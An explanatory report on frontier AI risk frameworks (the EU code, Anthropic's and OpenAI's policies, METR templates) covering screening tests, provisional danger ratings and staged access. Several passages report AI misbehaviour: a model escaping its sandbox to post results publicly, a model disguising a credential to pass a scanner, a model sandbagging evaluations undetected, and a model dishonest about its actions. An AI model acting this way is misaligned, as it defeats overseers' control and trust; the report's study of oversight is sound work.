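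A lighter-touch evaluation is meant to catch changes between full assessments, such as a jump in ability halfway through training. It can't clear a model for release, because a full assessment is compulsory before a model goes on the market.

The code lets a company skip some duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access after release, for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. A model may qualify if it scores no higher than this reference model on light benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk. The company must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

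This shortcut looks generous in two ways. First, a model on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the code's full assessment, provided the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Second, companies may ignore minor increases in ability that do not materially raise the risk. If each new model became the reference for the next, a series of minor increases could add up to a large one.

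Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) avoided this problem by comparing each model, in a preliminary assessment, with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment, so small gains added up. A new comprehensive assessment was due after a fourfold gain on automated tests in risky areas, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order one at any time. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary.

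Anthropic measured the fourfold gain in "effective compute". A model with this gain performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute, but its score isn't necessarily four times as high. Anthropic described how to measure effective compute as an open research question. It measured improvements in elicitation by calendar time because it had no measure of how much they added to performance.

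The comprehensive assessment was much more demanding. Staff had to map the likely routes to catastrophic harm, test versions of the model without safety training, consider what a realistic attacker could get out of the model, and forecast how much it might improve by the next round. Ideally this took about a month. If they still couldn't show that the model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic would apply the stronger safeguards.

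Waiting for a fourfold gain before running deeper tests is safe only if the last model was well below the threshold. If it was just below, a twofold gain could push the next model over the threshold without triggering a deeper test. The policy partly addressed this by letting the officer limit further training after a model tested just below the threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides testing in a similar way. OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with warning levels set in advance, on every model the framework covers. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It may recommend no further action if the scores are below the warning levels, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study, if it needs more evidence. OpenAI says it needs tests that can keep up with its more frequent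 releases. When early test results for its Astra model in August 2026 were too strong to rule out OpenAI's top level of hacking ability, the company continued testing before making a final decision, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

METR wrote its template for developers that are well behind the leaders. Such a developer would treat its model as safe from catastrophic risks if it scored below the leading models of, say, early 2024 on general benchmarks, scored well below both those models and human experts on tests of dangerous knowledge, and had no special training on chemical or biological data. If the model failed any of these conditions, the developer would run fuller evaluations and repeat them after a fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months, much as Anthropic's policy required.

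Knowing that a model is less capable than the leading models is reassuring only while the leading models are harmless. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. By August, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) listed three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose developers were treating them as possibly above a biological threshold. The draft therefore uses comparison to flag risk as well as to rule it out. A developer would presume that a model with scores similar to theirs on biology benchmarks is also above the threshold, unless better evidence shows otherwise.

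The EU code has the strongest legal basis of these schemes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool, but the duties it helps companies meet are binding. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission starts enforcing them. METR's templates bind only the companies that adopt them. The company policies are still changing. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its 2025 policy in February 2026, so the triggers above may no longer apply. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework too, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves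 from research to internal use, and again before public release. Scalable evaluations and deep dives may survive within that process, perhaps in a different form.

### When a screen is worth running

A test has value only if some result would change what the developer does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is above a danger threshold. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 100, and putting safeguards on a harmless model costs 5, perhaps in lost sales. Suppose also, for simplicity, that safeguards on a dangerous model work perfectly and cost nothing.

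Without a test, releasing the model unprotected has an expected cost of 10, which is 10% of 100. Using safeguards has an expected cost of 4.5, because 90% of the time they are needless. Safeguards are therefore the better choice. Now add a screen with 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity, and use safeguards only on the models that it flags:

| | Flagged, so safeguards | Cleared, so no safeguards |
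|---|---|---|
| **Above the threshold** | 9.5% of models, no cost | 0.5% of models, costing 0.5 on average |
| **Below the threshold** | 36% of models, costing 1.8 on average | 54% of models, no cost |

The expected cost falls from 4.5 to 2.3, so the screen is worth up to 2.2 per model. Nearly all of the saving comes from sparing harmless models, but screening carries a 1 in 200 chance of releasing a dangerous one unprotected.

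A screen with 50% sensitivity is worth nothing here, because the developer should keep the safeguards whatever the result. After the screen clears a model, the chance of danger is still 8.5%, and with the losses assumed here, releasing without safeguards makes sense only if that chance is below about 4.8%. Even perfect specificity would lower it only to 5.3%. At 60% specificity, a screen has to catch more than 73% of dangerous models to have any value. A developer that trusted the 50% screen anyway would raise its expected loss to 6.8, which is worse than running no test.

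Suppose a deeper test never makes a mistake and costs 2 per model. Giving it only to the 45.5% of models that the screen flags costs an average of 0.91 per model, and the dangers that the screen misses add 0.5. The total is 1.41 before paying for the screen, so screening first is cheaper than giving every model the deeper test as long as the screen costs less than 0.59 per model.

If the deep test cost less than about 0.9, it would be better to give it to every model, even if the screen were free. Some cyber tests, like AISI's Zero Energy network, are slow to build but cheap to run. Once such a test exists, there is little reason to reserve it for suspicious models. Screening makes much more sense when each deep test needs laboratory work or weeks of experts' time.

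The result also depends on the size of the loss from an unsafe release. If that loss were more than 540 instead of 100, even the better screen would be worthless on its own, because the remaining chance of danger, just under 1%, would be too high to justify release. Nobody has measured this loss for a real AI model.

### What happens when the screen is wrong

The most serious objection to this approach is that a dangerous model that passes the screen gets no deeper test. The developer therefore doesn't learn that the screen failed and may go on trusting it. Deeper tests can correct only the opposite error, in which the screen flags a safe model.

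OpenAI's framework partly addresses this with periodic deep dives to check the automated tests. But spot checks on cleared models would rarely find a mistake, since only 1 cleared model in 109 is dangerous in the worked example. It would be more efficient to run the screen on models already known to be dangerous and count how many it flags. However, to be 95% confident that a screen catches more than 73% of them, a developer would need at least ten such models and a screen that flagged every one. Few developers have ten, and ten versions of one model would be much weaker evidence than ten unrelated models.

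Advocates can also reply that screening is repeated. Anthropic's six-month trigger gave evaluators another chance to catch a dangerous model, and the EU code adds monitoring after release. Repetition helps when the model has changed or when people have found better ways of using it. OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a result that clears a model should expire. But repeating a screen doesn't fix gaps in it. If it contains no task related to code-breaking, it will miss a code-breaking model every time. The EU code handles this better because it requires a full assessment before release, whatever the light tests found. This matters most for open-weight models, which a developer can't recall.

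Screening tests also become less useful as models improve. Once every new model passes the easy tasks, the screen flags all of them for deeper testing and no longer saves any work. Mougan and colleagues would switch to a harder test, which works as long as one exists. Even Zero Energy lasted less time than AISI had expected.

A screen can stop being useful well before that point. In the worked example, if the chance that a new model is dangerous rises from 10% to more than 37.5%, a clear result no longer justifies release without safeguards. Developers of the most advanced models may already be in that position for some abilities, and they should go straight to the deeper tests for those. Screening suits the much larger number of less advanced models.

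Developers usually choose their own screens. METR's template leaves the cut-off scores blank for the company to fill in, and companies that sign the EU code choose their own trigger points, although they have to justify them and show the AI Office the unredacted document. Developers have a strong incentive to be lenient, because they pay for needless safeguards while other people bear most of the harm from a missed danger. If the developer in the worked example bears only a tenth of the loss, or 10, its expected loss is 1 from releasing the model untested and 4.5 from using safeguards. Even if the screen flagged the model, a purely self-interested developer would still release it unprotected, because its expected loss would be 2.1, against 4 with safeguards.

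Setting the warning levels in advance, as OpenAI does, stops a company from moving them after a bad result, but the company can still set lenient ones. METR's template has the developer publish its scores with each release and consult an outside auditor every three to six months, which would make lenient levels easier to spot. Mougan and colleagues have the regulator decide which test to require. This is the best of the three approaches because the regulator doesn't profit when a model passes. But if the developer still runs the test, it can lower the score by making little effort to bring out what the model can do.

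## Assuming the higher level of danger until it is ruled out

Screening can clear models that score low enough, but the most capable models seldom do. Their developers then have to decide how to treat a model that they can't show to be either safe or dangerous. Under provisional classification, they assume the model is above the capability threshold, apply the safeguards for that level immediately, and determine later whether it is. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI has since done it with ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra.

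### Reversing the burden of proof

Suppose testers can narrow a model's ability down to a range. If the whole range is below the threshold, they have ruled the danger out, and if it is all above, they have confirmed it. If the range includes the threshold, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Ordinarily, a product goes without extra safeguards until someone shows that it needs them. Provisional classification instead requires the developer to show that the model is below the threshold, so a model whose range includes the threshold gets the same safeguards as one clearly above it.

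The main argument for assuming the higher level of danger is that missing a danger does much more harm than guarding against one that doesn't exist. In the worked example on screening, safeguards were the better choice whenever the chance of danger was above about 4.8%. A developer that can't tell which side of the danger threshold its model is on should put the chance far higher than 4.8%. It can also remove safeguards later if they prove needless, but it has no way to recall a stolen copy of the model.

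Early tests also give poor grounds for reassurance. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations in the policy's first year had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. Anthropic also found that it couldn't measure with confidence the sixfold buffer that the original policy called for between a model and the threshold. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to make an affirmative case that each model was far enough below each threshold.

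Assuming the higher level of danger until it is ruled out allows a decision to be made before the measurement it would normally depend on is complete. Measuring a dangerous ability can take months, but testers can often tell within days that they won't be able to rule it out.

A developer that assumed the worst about everything it couldn't disprove would never release anything, so it still has to rule out some higher level of danger. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the protections of its third safety level, for example, it also ruled out the need for more advanced protections. Weaker evidence may be enough to rule out a higher level because its threshold is further from what the model appears able to do.

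### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its models before Claude Opus 4 had ASL-2 protections, which included training a model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and defending its weights (the trained parameters) against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 protections were for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

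*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, had not needed ASL-3 protections. Anthropic thought a near-future model might, so it prepared them in advance. It then released Claude Opus 4 with those protections without having determined whether the model required them. Anthropic promised to keep testing and reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

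The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful content. Anthropic aimed them at long, detailed help with making a weapon and accepted that a user might still get a single, commonly available fact. It also used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. The weights are so large that copying them out at that rate would take a long time, which gives staff a chance to notice a theft.

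Anthropic also saw acting early as a chance to build and refine these protections before it needed them. This seems right, because a company that waits for proof of danger has to design its safeguards when the dangerous model already exists.

Even after later testing, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was still substantially uncertain whether some of its models had passed its thresholds, though they had clearly approached them. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical forum post, had been confused about how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. For someone using Claude Opus 4 on the day of its release, there was no difference. A provisional rating differs only in that the developer promises to keep testing, so it matters a good deal whether the tests ever produce an answer.

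### OpenAI's first two precautionary ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. By June 2025 OpenAI's models were approaching High in biology, and the company published its plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as High as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

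In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, again without definitive evidence. The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. By August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed earlier models at the High threshold, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.3-Codex. If GPT-5.6 Sol was above the threshold, the February rating was at worst a few months early, though this doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was above it too.

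Assuming the higher level of danger also makes sense whenever abilities are rising quickly. If one model turns out to be less dangerous than assumed, the next often does reach that level, so the developer's only loss is from applying the safeguards earlier than needed.

### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, which was still in development. A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra the night before, with a few days of test results and the opinions of some experts.

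OpenAI acted on that conclusion immediately by pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the weights. It also monitored Astra for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including during training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

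OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that during the next 25 days, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test. Astra might also have seen the answers in its training data, a problem known as contamination.

OpenAI therefore built a private test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in one widely used browser component. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. This made it unlikely that Astra was just remembering answers. But the tasks still started from known flaws, while the Critical threshold concerns unknown ones. Astra did find and use two unknown flaws during the test, which gave some unplanned evidence of that ability.

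Expert-led assessments came closest to testing what the threshold's definition describes. Specialists tested Astra on a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold. That conclusion still required some judgement, because the definition refers to many systems and OpenAI's account describes two. Astra's later success on the UK institute's Zero Energy network supports the conclusion.

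If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before acting, its staff would have used a Critical model under weaker controls during those weeks, and the company would have started work on the safeguards much later. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could therefore announce on the same day that Astra met the threshold and that the company considered the safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later.

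The rating did not cause all of the delay. OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July, and it held back certain larger training runs until 28 August. It might have tightened its controls that summer even without the rating. This case is still the best evidence for provisional classification, because OpenAI made the assumption publicly, tested it, and reported the result within a month.

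### What needless safeguards cost

In the worked example, a needless safeguard cost the developer some sales. Real safeguards also burden other people. Anthropic accepted that its classifiers would occasionally block legitimate questions, and a biologist whose legitimate work triggers a classifier gains nothing from the precaution.

The objection is stronger in cybersecurity because the same ability can be used for attack and defence. A model that finds unknown flaws can help a company repair them before criminals find them. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. The monitoring could also slow or stop tasks unrelated to security, especially long-running ones. If attackers have other tools that are nearly as good, such restrictions could leave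 defenders worse off.

The burden on defenders is a reason to design safeguards carefully, and perhaps to exempt vetted defenders, as OpenAI planned to do. It is a weaker reason to wait. During the weeks when nobody knew whether Astra was Critical, defenders outside OpenAI could not use it anyway, and most of the early restrictions applied to OpenAI's own staff. The burden grows with time after release, so it depends on how long a provisional rating lasts.

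### When no test can settle the question

A provisional rating might last indefinitely. Anthropic described how this could happen when it explained its policy rewrite in February 2026. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either, a situation the company called the "zone of ambiguity". To settle the question, it supported an extensive trial in which people did laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

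Another weakness of slow tests is that they can confirm a higher danger rating for newer models but can hardly ever lift one. Suppose a trial takes six months and a more capable model appears every three. When the trial ends, the developer is already two models ahead. If the trial finds that the old model was above the threshold, the newer ones almost certainly are too, but if the old model was below it, the developer has learned little about the newer ones and has to keep their safeguards.

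This also makes the trial a poor investment. Suppose safeguards cost 5 per model, the trial costs 20, and there is an even chance that it clears the model. If the verdict applies to one model, the expected saving is 2.5, so it would have to apply to more than eight models before the trial saved money. A company considering only its own costs would keep the safeguards and skip the trial, so it wouldn't learn whether they were needed.

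Astra's rating did not stay in this zone because cyberattack ability can be tested directly. Testers can give a model a copy of some software, see whether it finds an unknown flaw, and check that the attack works. A few successes are strong evidence of the ability. Biology has no equivalent test, because nobody can responsibly ask a novice to make a weapon, so researchers have to study harmless substitutes. Even in cybersecurity, danger is much easier to confirm than to rule out. To show that Astra was not Critical, OpenAI would have needed it to fail against many systems despite a determined effort to make it succeed.

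Low scores may also become harder to trust. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI found this under artificial conditions, and in its other tests Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But if a more capable model can hide its ability, a low score is weaker evidence that the ability is absent, and the developer needs that evidence to lower the assumed level of danger.

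Developers could at least say in advance what result would remove a provisional rating and when they expect to have it. Anthropic stated neither in its announcement of Claude Opus 4. If no feasible test could remove the rating, the developer should call it permanent and judge the safeguards as permanent measures, including the burden they place on users.

### The developer as its own judge

OpenAI defined Critical, ran the tests, and decided both that Astra met the definition and that its own safeguards were good enough for release. It had said it would work with government agencies and some AI safety organisations to test the model's abilities, but it made the final decision itself.

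A company's decision to rate its own model as dangerous deserves more trust than a decision to clear it, since the rating usually costs the company money. A sceptic could reply that a dangerous model sounds impressive, which may help sales. The conflict of interest is greater when the company then decides what the rating requires. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came from many people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. That may well be correct, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether Anthropic had corrected the standard or relaxed it to meet a deadline.

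The company also decides how to rule out the next level up. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It reasonably argued that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. But the change left outsiders with less to check two months later, when Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 needed nothing stronger than ASL-3.

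### Anthropic's move from thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force at the time of Claude Opus 4, promised that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise in February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit the company to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

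The zone of ambiguity was one of Anthropic's reasons. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty left it with a weak public case. It also found the political climate hostile to regulation. It doubted that one company could meet the requirements for more dangerous models, citing, for example, a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible. Finally, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

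The new policy keeps capability thresholds, but crossing one no longer triggers a fixed list of safeguards. Instead, Anthropic describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make at each threshold. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which covers its models' abilities, how they could cause harm, the safeguards in place and the overall level of risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide whether development can continue. Outside review is required if a report both covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 it has also been required whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, requests it.

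Anthropic can judge that the overall risk is low, because the safeguards work or because the model shows no sign of wanting to do harm, without first deciding whether an ability is just above or just below a threshold. This partly avoids the problem of ratings that are never settled. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer did not intend) on a chain of claims, the first of which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. In the limitations section, Anthropic concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

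According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the August report also disclosed that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded the company's own February verdict. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) adds that Anthropic raised one risk rating, for models that tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low". These disclosures support periodic reporting, because a provisional rating protects people only while the safeguards are running, and a company that never rechecks may not notice that they are off.

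The threshold for automated AI research shows what is lost under the new approach. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of this threshold then in force, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was more than the policy required. Anthropic then changed the definition twice after version 3.0 of the policy. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. For example, if the effective scale of training had been growing ninefold each year, doubling the rate would mean growth of about 81-fold each year.

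METR, the evaluation organisation, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That interval includes the threshold of 2, so the result would count as a crossing if Anthropic had to rule one out. Under version 3.4, however, the threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is, so the burden of proof has partly moved back to those who suspect danger.

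METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and judged that the threshold had already been crossed. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic did so.

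On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen its current models do. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the safety document for Anthropic's newest released model, dated 9 November, put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Acting on a forecast in this way goes a step further than provisional classification, which at least begins with test results from an existing model.

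Critics object that under version 3 a crossing has few automatic consequences. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, sets out Nathan Calvin's charge that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing costly steps the company had taken anyway, including very aggressive filtering of biological content and the delayed release of its Mythos model. Version 3.4 keeps a duty to delay, but only in limited circumstances, one of which is that Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

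The Astra case supports the critics to some extent. OpenAI slowed its own model for several weeks under a threshold policy, without waiting for its rivals, which suggests that a company can keep such a promise alone when the delay is short. Anthropic has also slowed down since then. In a 30 November post quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and described this as a step it had taken on its own. With a threshold policy, by contrast, outsiders know beforehand when a company ought to slow down, so they can complain if it doesn't.

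Some of the new commitments have produced results. Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public bug-hunting programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that, by the company's own assessment, it met this goal in October, almost three months early.

### Whether a provisional rating has ever come down

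There appears to be no public case of a developer lowering a provisional rating after further tests. OpenAI has instead strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026, and Anthropic's current policy is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic did clear Claude Sonnet 3.7, but before it had applied the stronger safeguards to any model.

The closest thing to a reduction applied to a threshold rather than a model. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, at the level the company had first specified, did not require ASL-3. It turned that threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards.

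The lack of reductions could mean that the ratings have been right or that nobody has checked them. Of the four provisional ratings described here, further testing has publicly confirmed one, Astra's, and the other three seem to be unresolved. One confirmed rating provides almost no information about how often the method raises a false alarm, since it is compatible at the 95% confidence level with false alarms in up to 95% of cases.

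During the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, the CDC could withdraw its advice on closing schools within days because mild cases kept arriving even without a planned study. AI developers have to run tests to get the evidence that would lower a rating, and by the time they have it they may no longer care about the model. Finishing some of the slow tests on retired models such as Claude Opus 4 would still be worthwhile. The results would come too late to change the safeguards on those models, but they would show how often developers had assumed a danger that wasn't there.

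## Learning by widening access in steps

Without a planned study, a developer can gather evidence about an AI model only while people are using it. Under staged access, the developer first lets a few people use the model for a few purposes, watches what happens, and allows more people and purposes as evidence of safety builds up.

The argument for widening access in steps is that some facts about a model's harms emerge only in use. Users find applications that testers didn't think of, and a model may behave differently when it works alongside other AI systems or runs for days instead of minutes. A developer could wait indefinitely for tests to settle these questions, but releasing the model to everybody at once may cause serious harm before the developer learns the answers.

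### From GPT-2 to a general rule

OpenAI tried an early version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing in a plausible style. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released progressively larger versions: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

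Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied the risks. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, readers found text from the full model only slightly more credible than text from the 774-million-parameter version, scoring them 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output. By November, the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

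That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because anyone could download GPT-2, and OpenAI couldn't see what people did with their copies or take them back. OpenAI staged the release by model size, not by number of users, so staging helped only if a small model's behaviour was a good guide to a larger one's. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University trained and published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, so OpenAI's final delay probably did little to limit access to a model of that size.

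Developers gained more control when they began keeping models on their own servers, where they can monitor use and withdraw a model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) turned staged access into a general rule, under which developers expose a model more widely to the outside world as they gather evidence that it is safe. This evidence comes from internal and external tests and from early, small-scale use.

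Besides the number of users, their list of what a developer can adjust includes which applications are allowed, whether the model can browse the web or run code, how many actions it can take in a row, whether users can train it further, and how closely the developer monitors its output. They also advise developers not to promise customers or investors a release date, since a company with a deadline will find it harder to stop after a bad result.

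### How a step limits the damage

In the formula *R = npL*, limiting the number of users and the length of a trial reduces *n*, the number of attempts. Limiting a model's tools and permissions can reduce *L*, the damage from each success. For example, a model that can read a company's files but can't change them may leak the files, but it won't delete them.

Suppose a fault costs each user an amount *c* per day, and there are *u* users. If the developer takes *t<sub>d</sub>* days to detect the fault and *t<sub>s</sub>* days to stop it, the damage is

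$$D = u \times c \times (t_d + t_s)$$

If the fault costs £10 per user per day and lasts a week, it would cost £7,000 in a trial with 100 users and £70 million in a release to a million users. The developer would discover the same fault in either case.

This works only if the developer can detect the harm and reverse it, or at least stop it, before the next step. Suppose a developer gives ten times as many people access each month, but a harm takes three months to become visible. By the time the developer sees what happened to the first 100 users, 100,000 people have the model. In general, if access grows by a factor of *g* in each step of length *T*, and the harm takes time *τ* to appear, the number of people with access will have grown by

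$$g^{\tau/T}$$

Each step should last long enough for the slowest harm the developer hopes to catch to appear. Few commercial schedules would allow this if that harm takes years.

Withdrawal may also come too late. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a harmless example. An unreleased model found a faster way to train a small language model, which was the aim of a public contest. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and posted them publicly. OpenAI quickly took down the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. Taking down the entry would have achieved just as little if it had contained instructions for a weapon.

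### A limited trial inside OpenAI

The contest entry came from one of the better-documented examples of staged access. OpenAI had trained the model to work on its own for very long periods, and earlier in 2026 it gave its own staff limited, monitored access. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, and the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour, partly because its controls judged one action at a time, and each could look acceptable on its own.

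OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reads a whole session and can halt it. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

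This is good evidence that use reveals failures that tests miss, and that a small trial can limit their scale. It's weaker evidence that the repairs worked, because OpenAI replayed the kind of failure it had designed the safeguards to catch, and a model doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a replay. Someone would need to test the safeguards on failures that OpenAI hadn't seen when it built them.

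### Three stages with a review between them

OpenAI set out its current stages for widening access to a model on 18 November 2026. In the research stage, it trains and tests the model in sandboxes with no live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, and it can reach the wider internet and the company's messages, code and internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the policy. External deployment makes the model available to other people and organisations. A model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

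OpenAI relies most on containment during training, because that is when it knows least about a model's alignment, or whether the model behaves as intended. As access widens, containment becomes impractical, and OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. The review before internal deployment is therefore especially important, because that is when a model leaves the sandbox.

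In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor in internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and would press ahead with tasks without asking permission. The review worked as intended, but the decision was fairly easy because OpenAI still had a new model to sell, GPT-6 Astra, released less than a month before, and planned to train later models from the same base.

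Access can also widen in steps after release. OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced cyber functions to only a handful of partners (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic had limited the first access to Claude Mythos Preview in a similar way. Starting with a few vetted partners is sensible for limiting damage, but it also limits what the developer learns. Reputable security firms may discover that a model accidentally breaks things. Their use won't show how criminals would use it, so a trial without incidents among them is little evidence about misuse.

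To make the reviews more rigorous, OpenAI has begun to use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries with dangerous equipment have long used them. In late September, OpenAI proposed applying them to reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes guidelines on alignment, containment and monitoring. For example, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set rates at which this would block further progress. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

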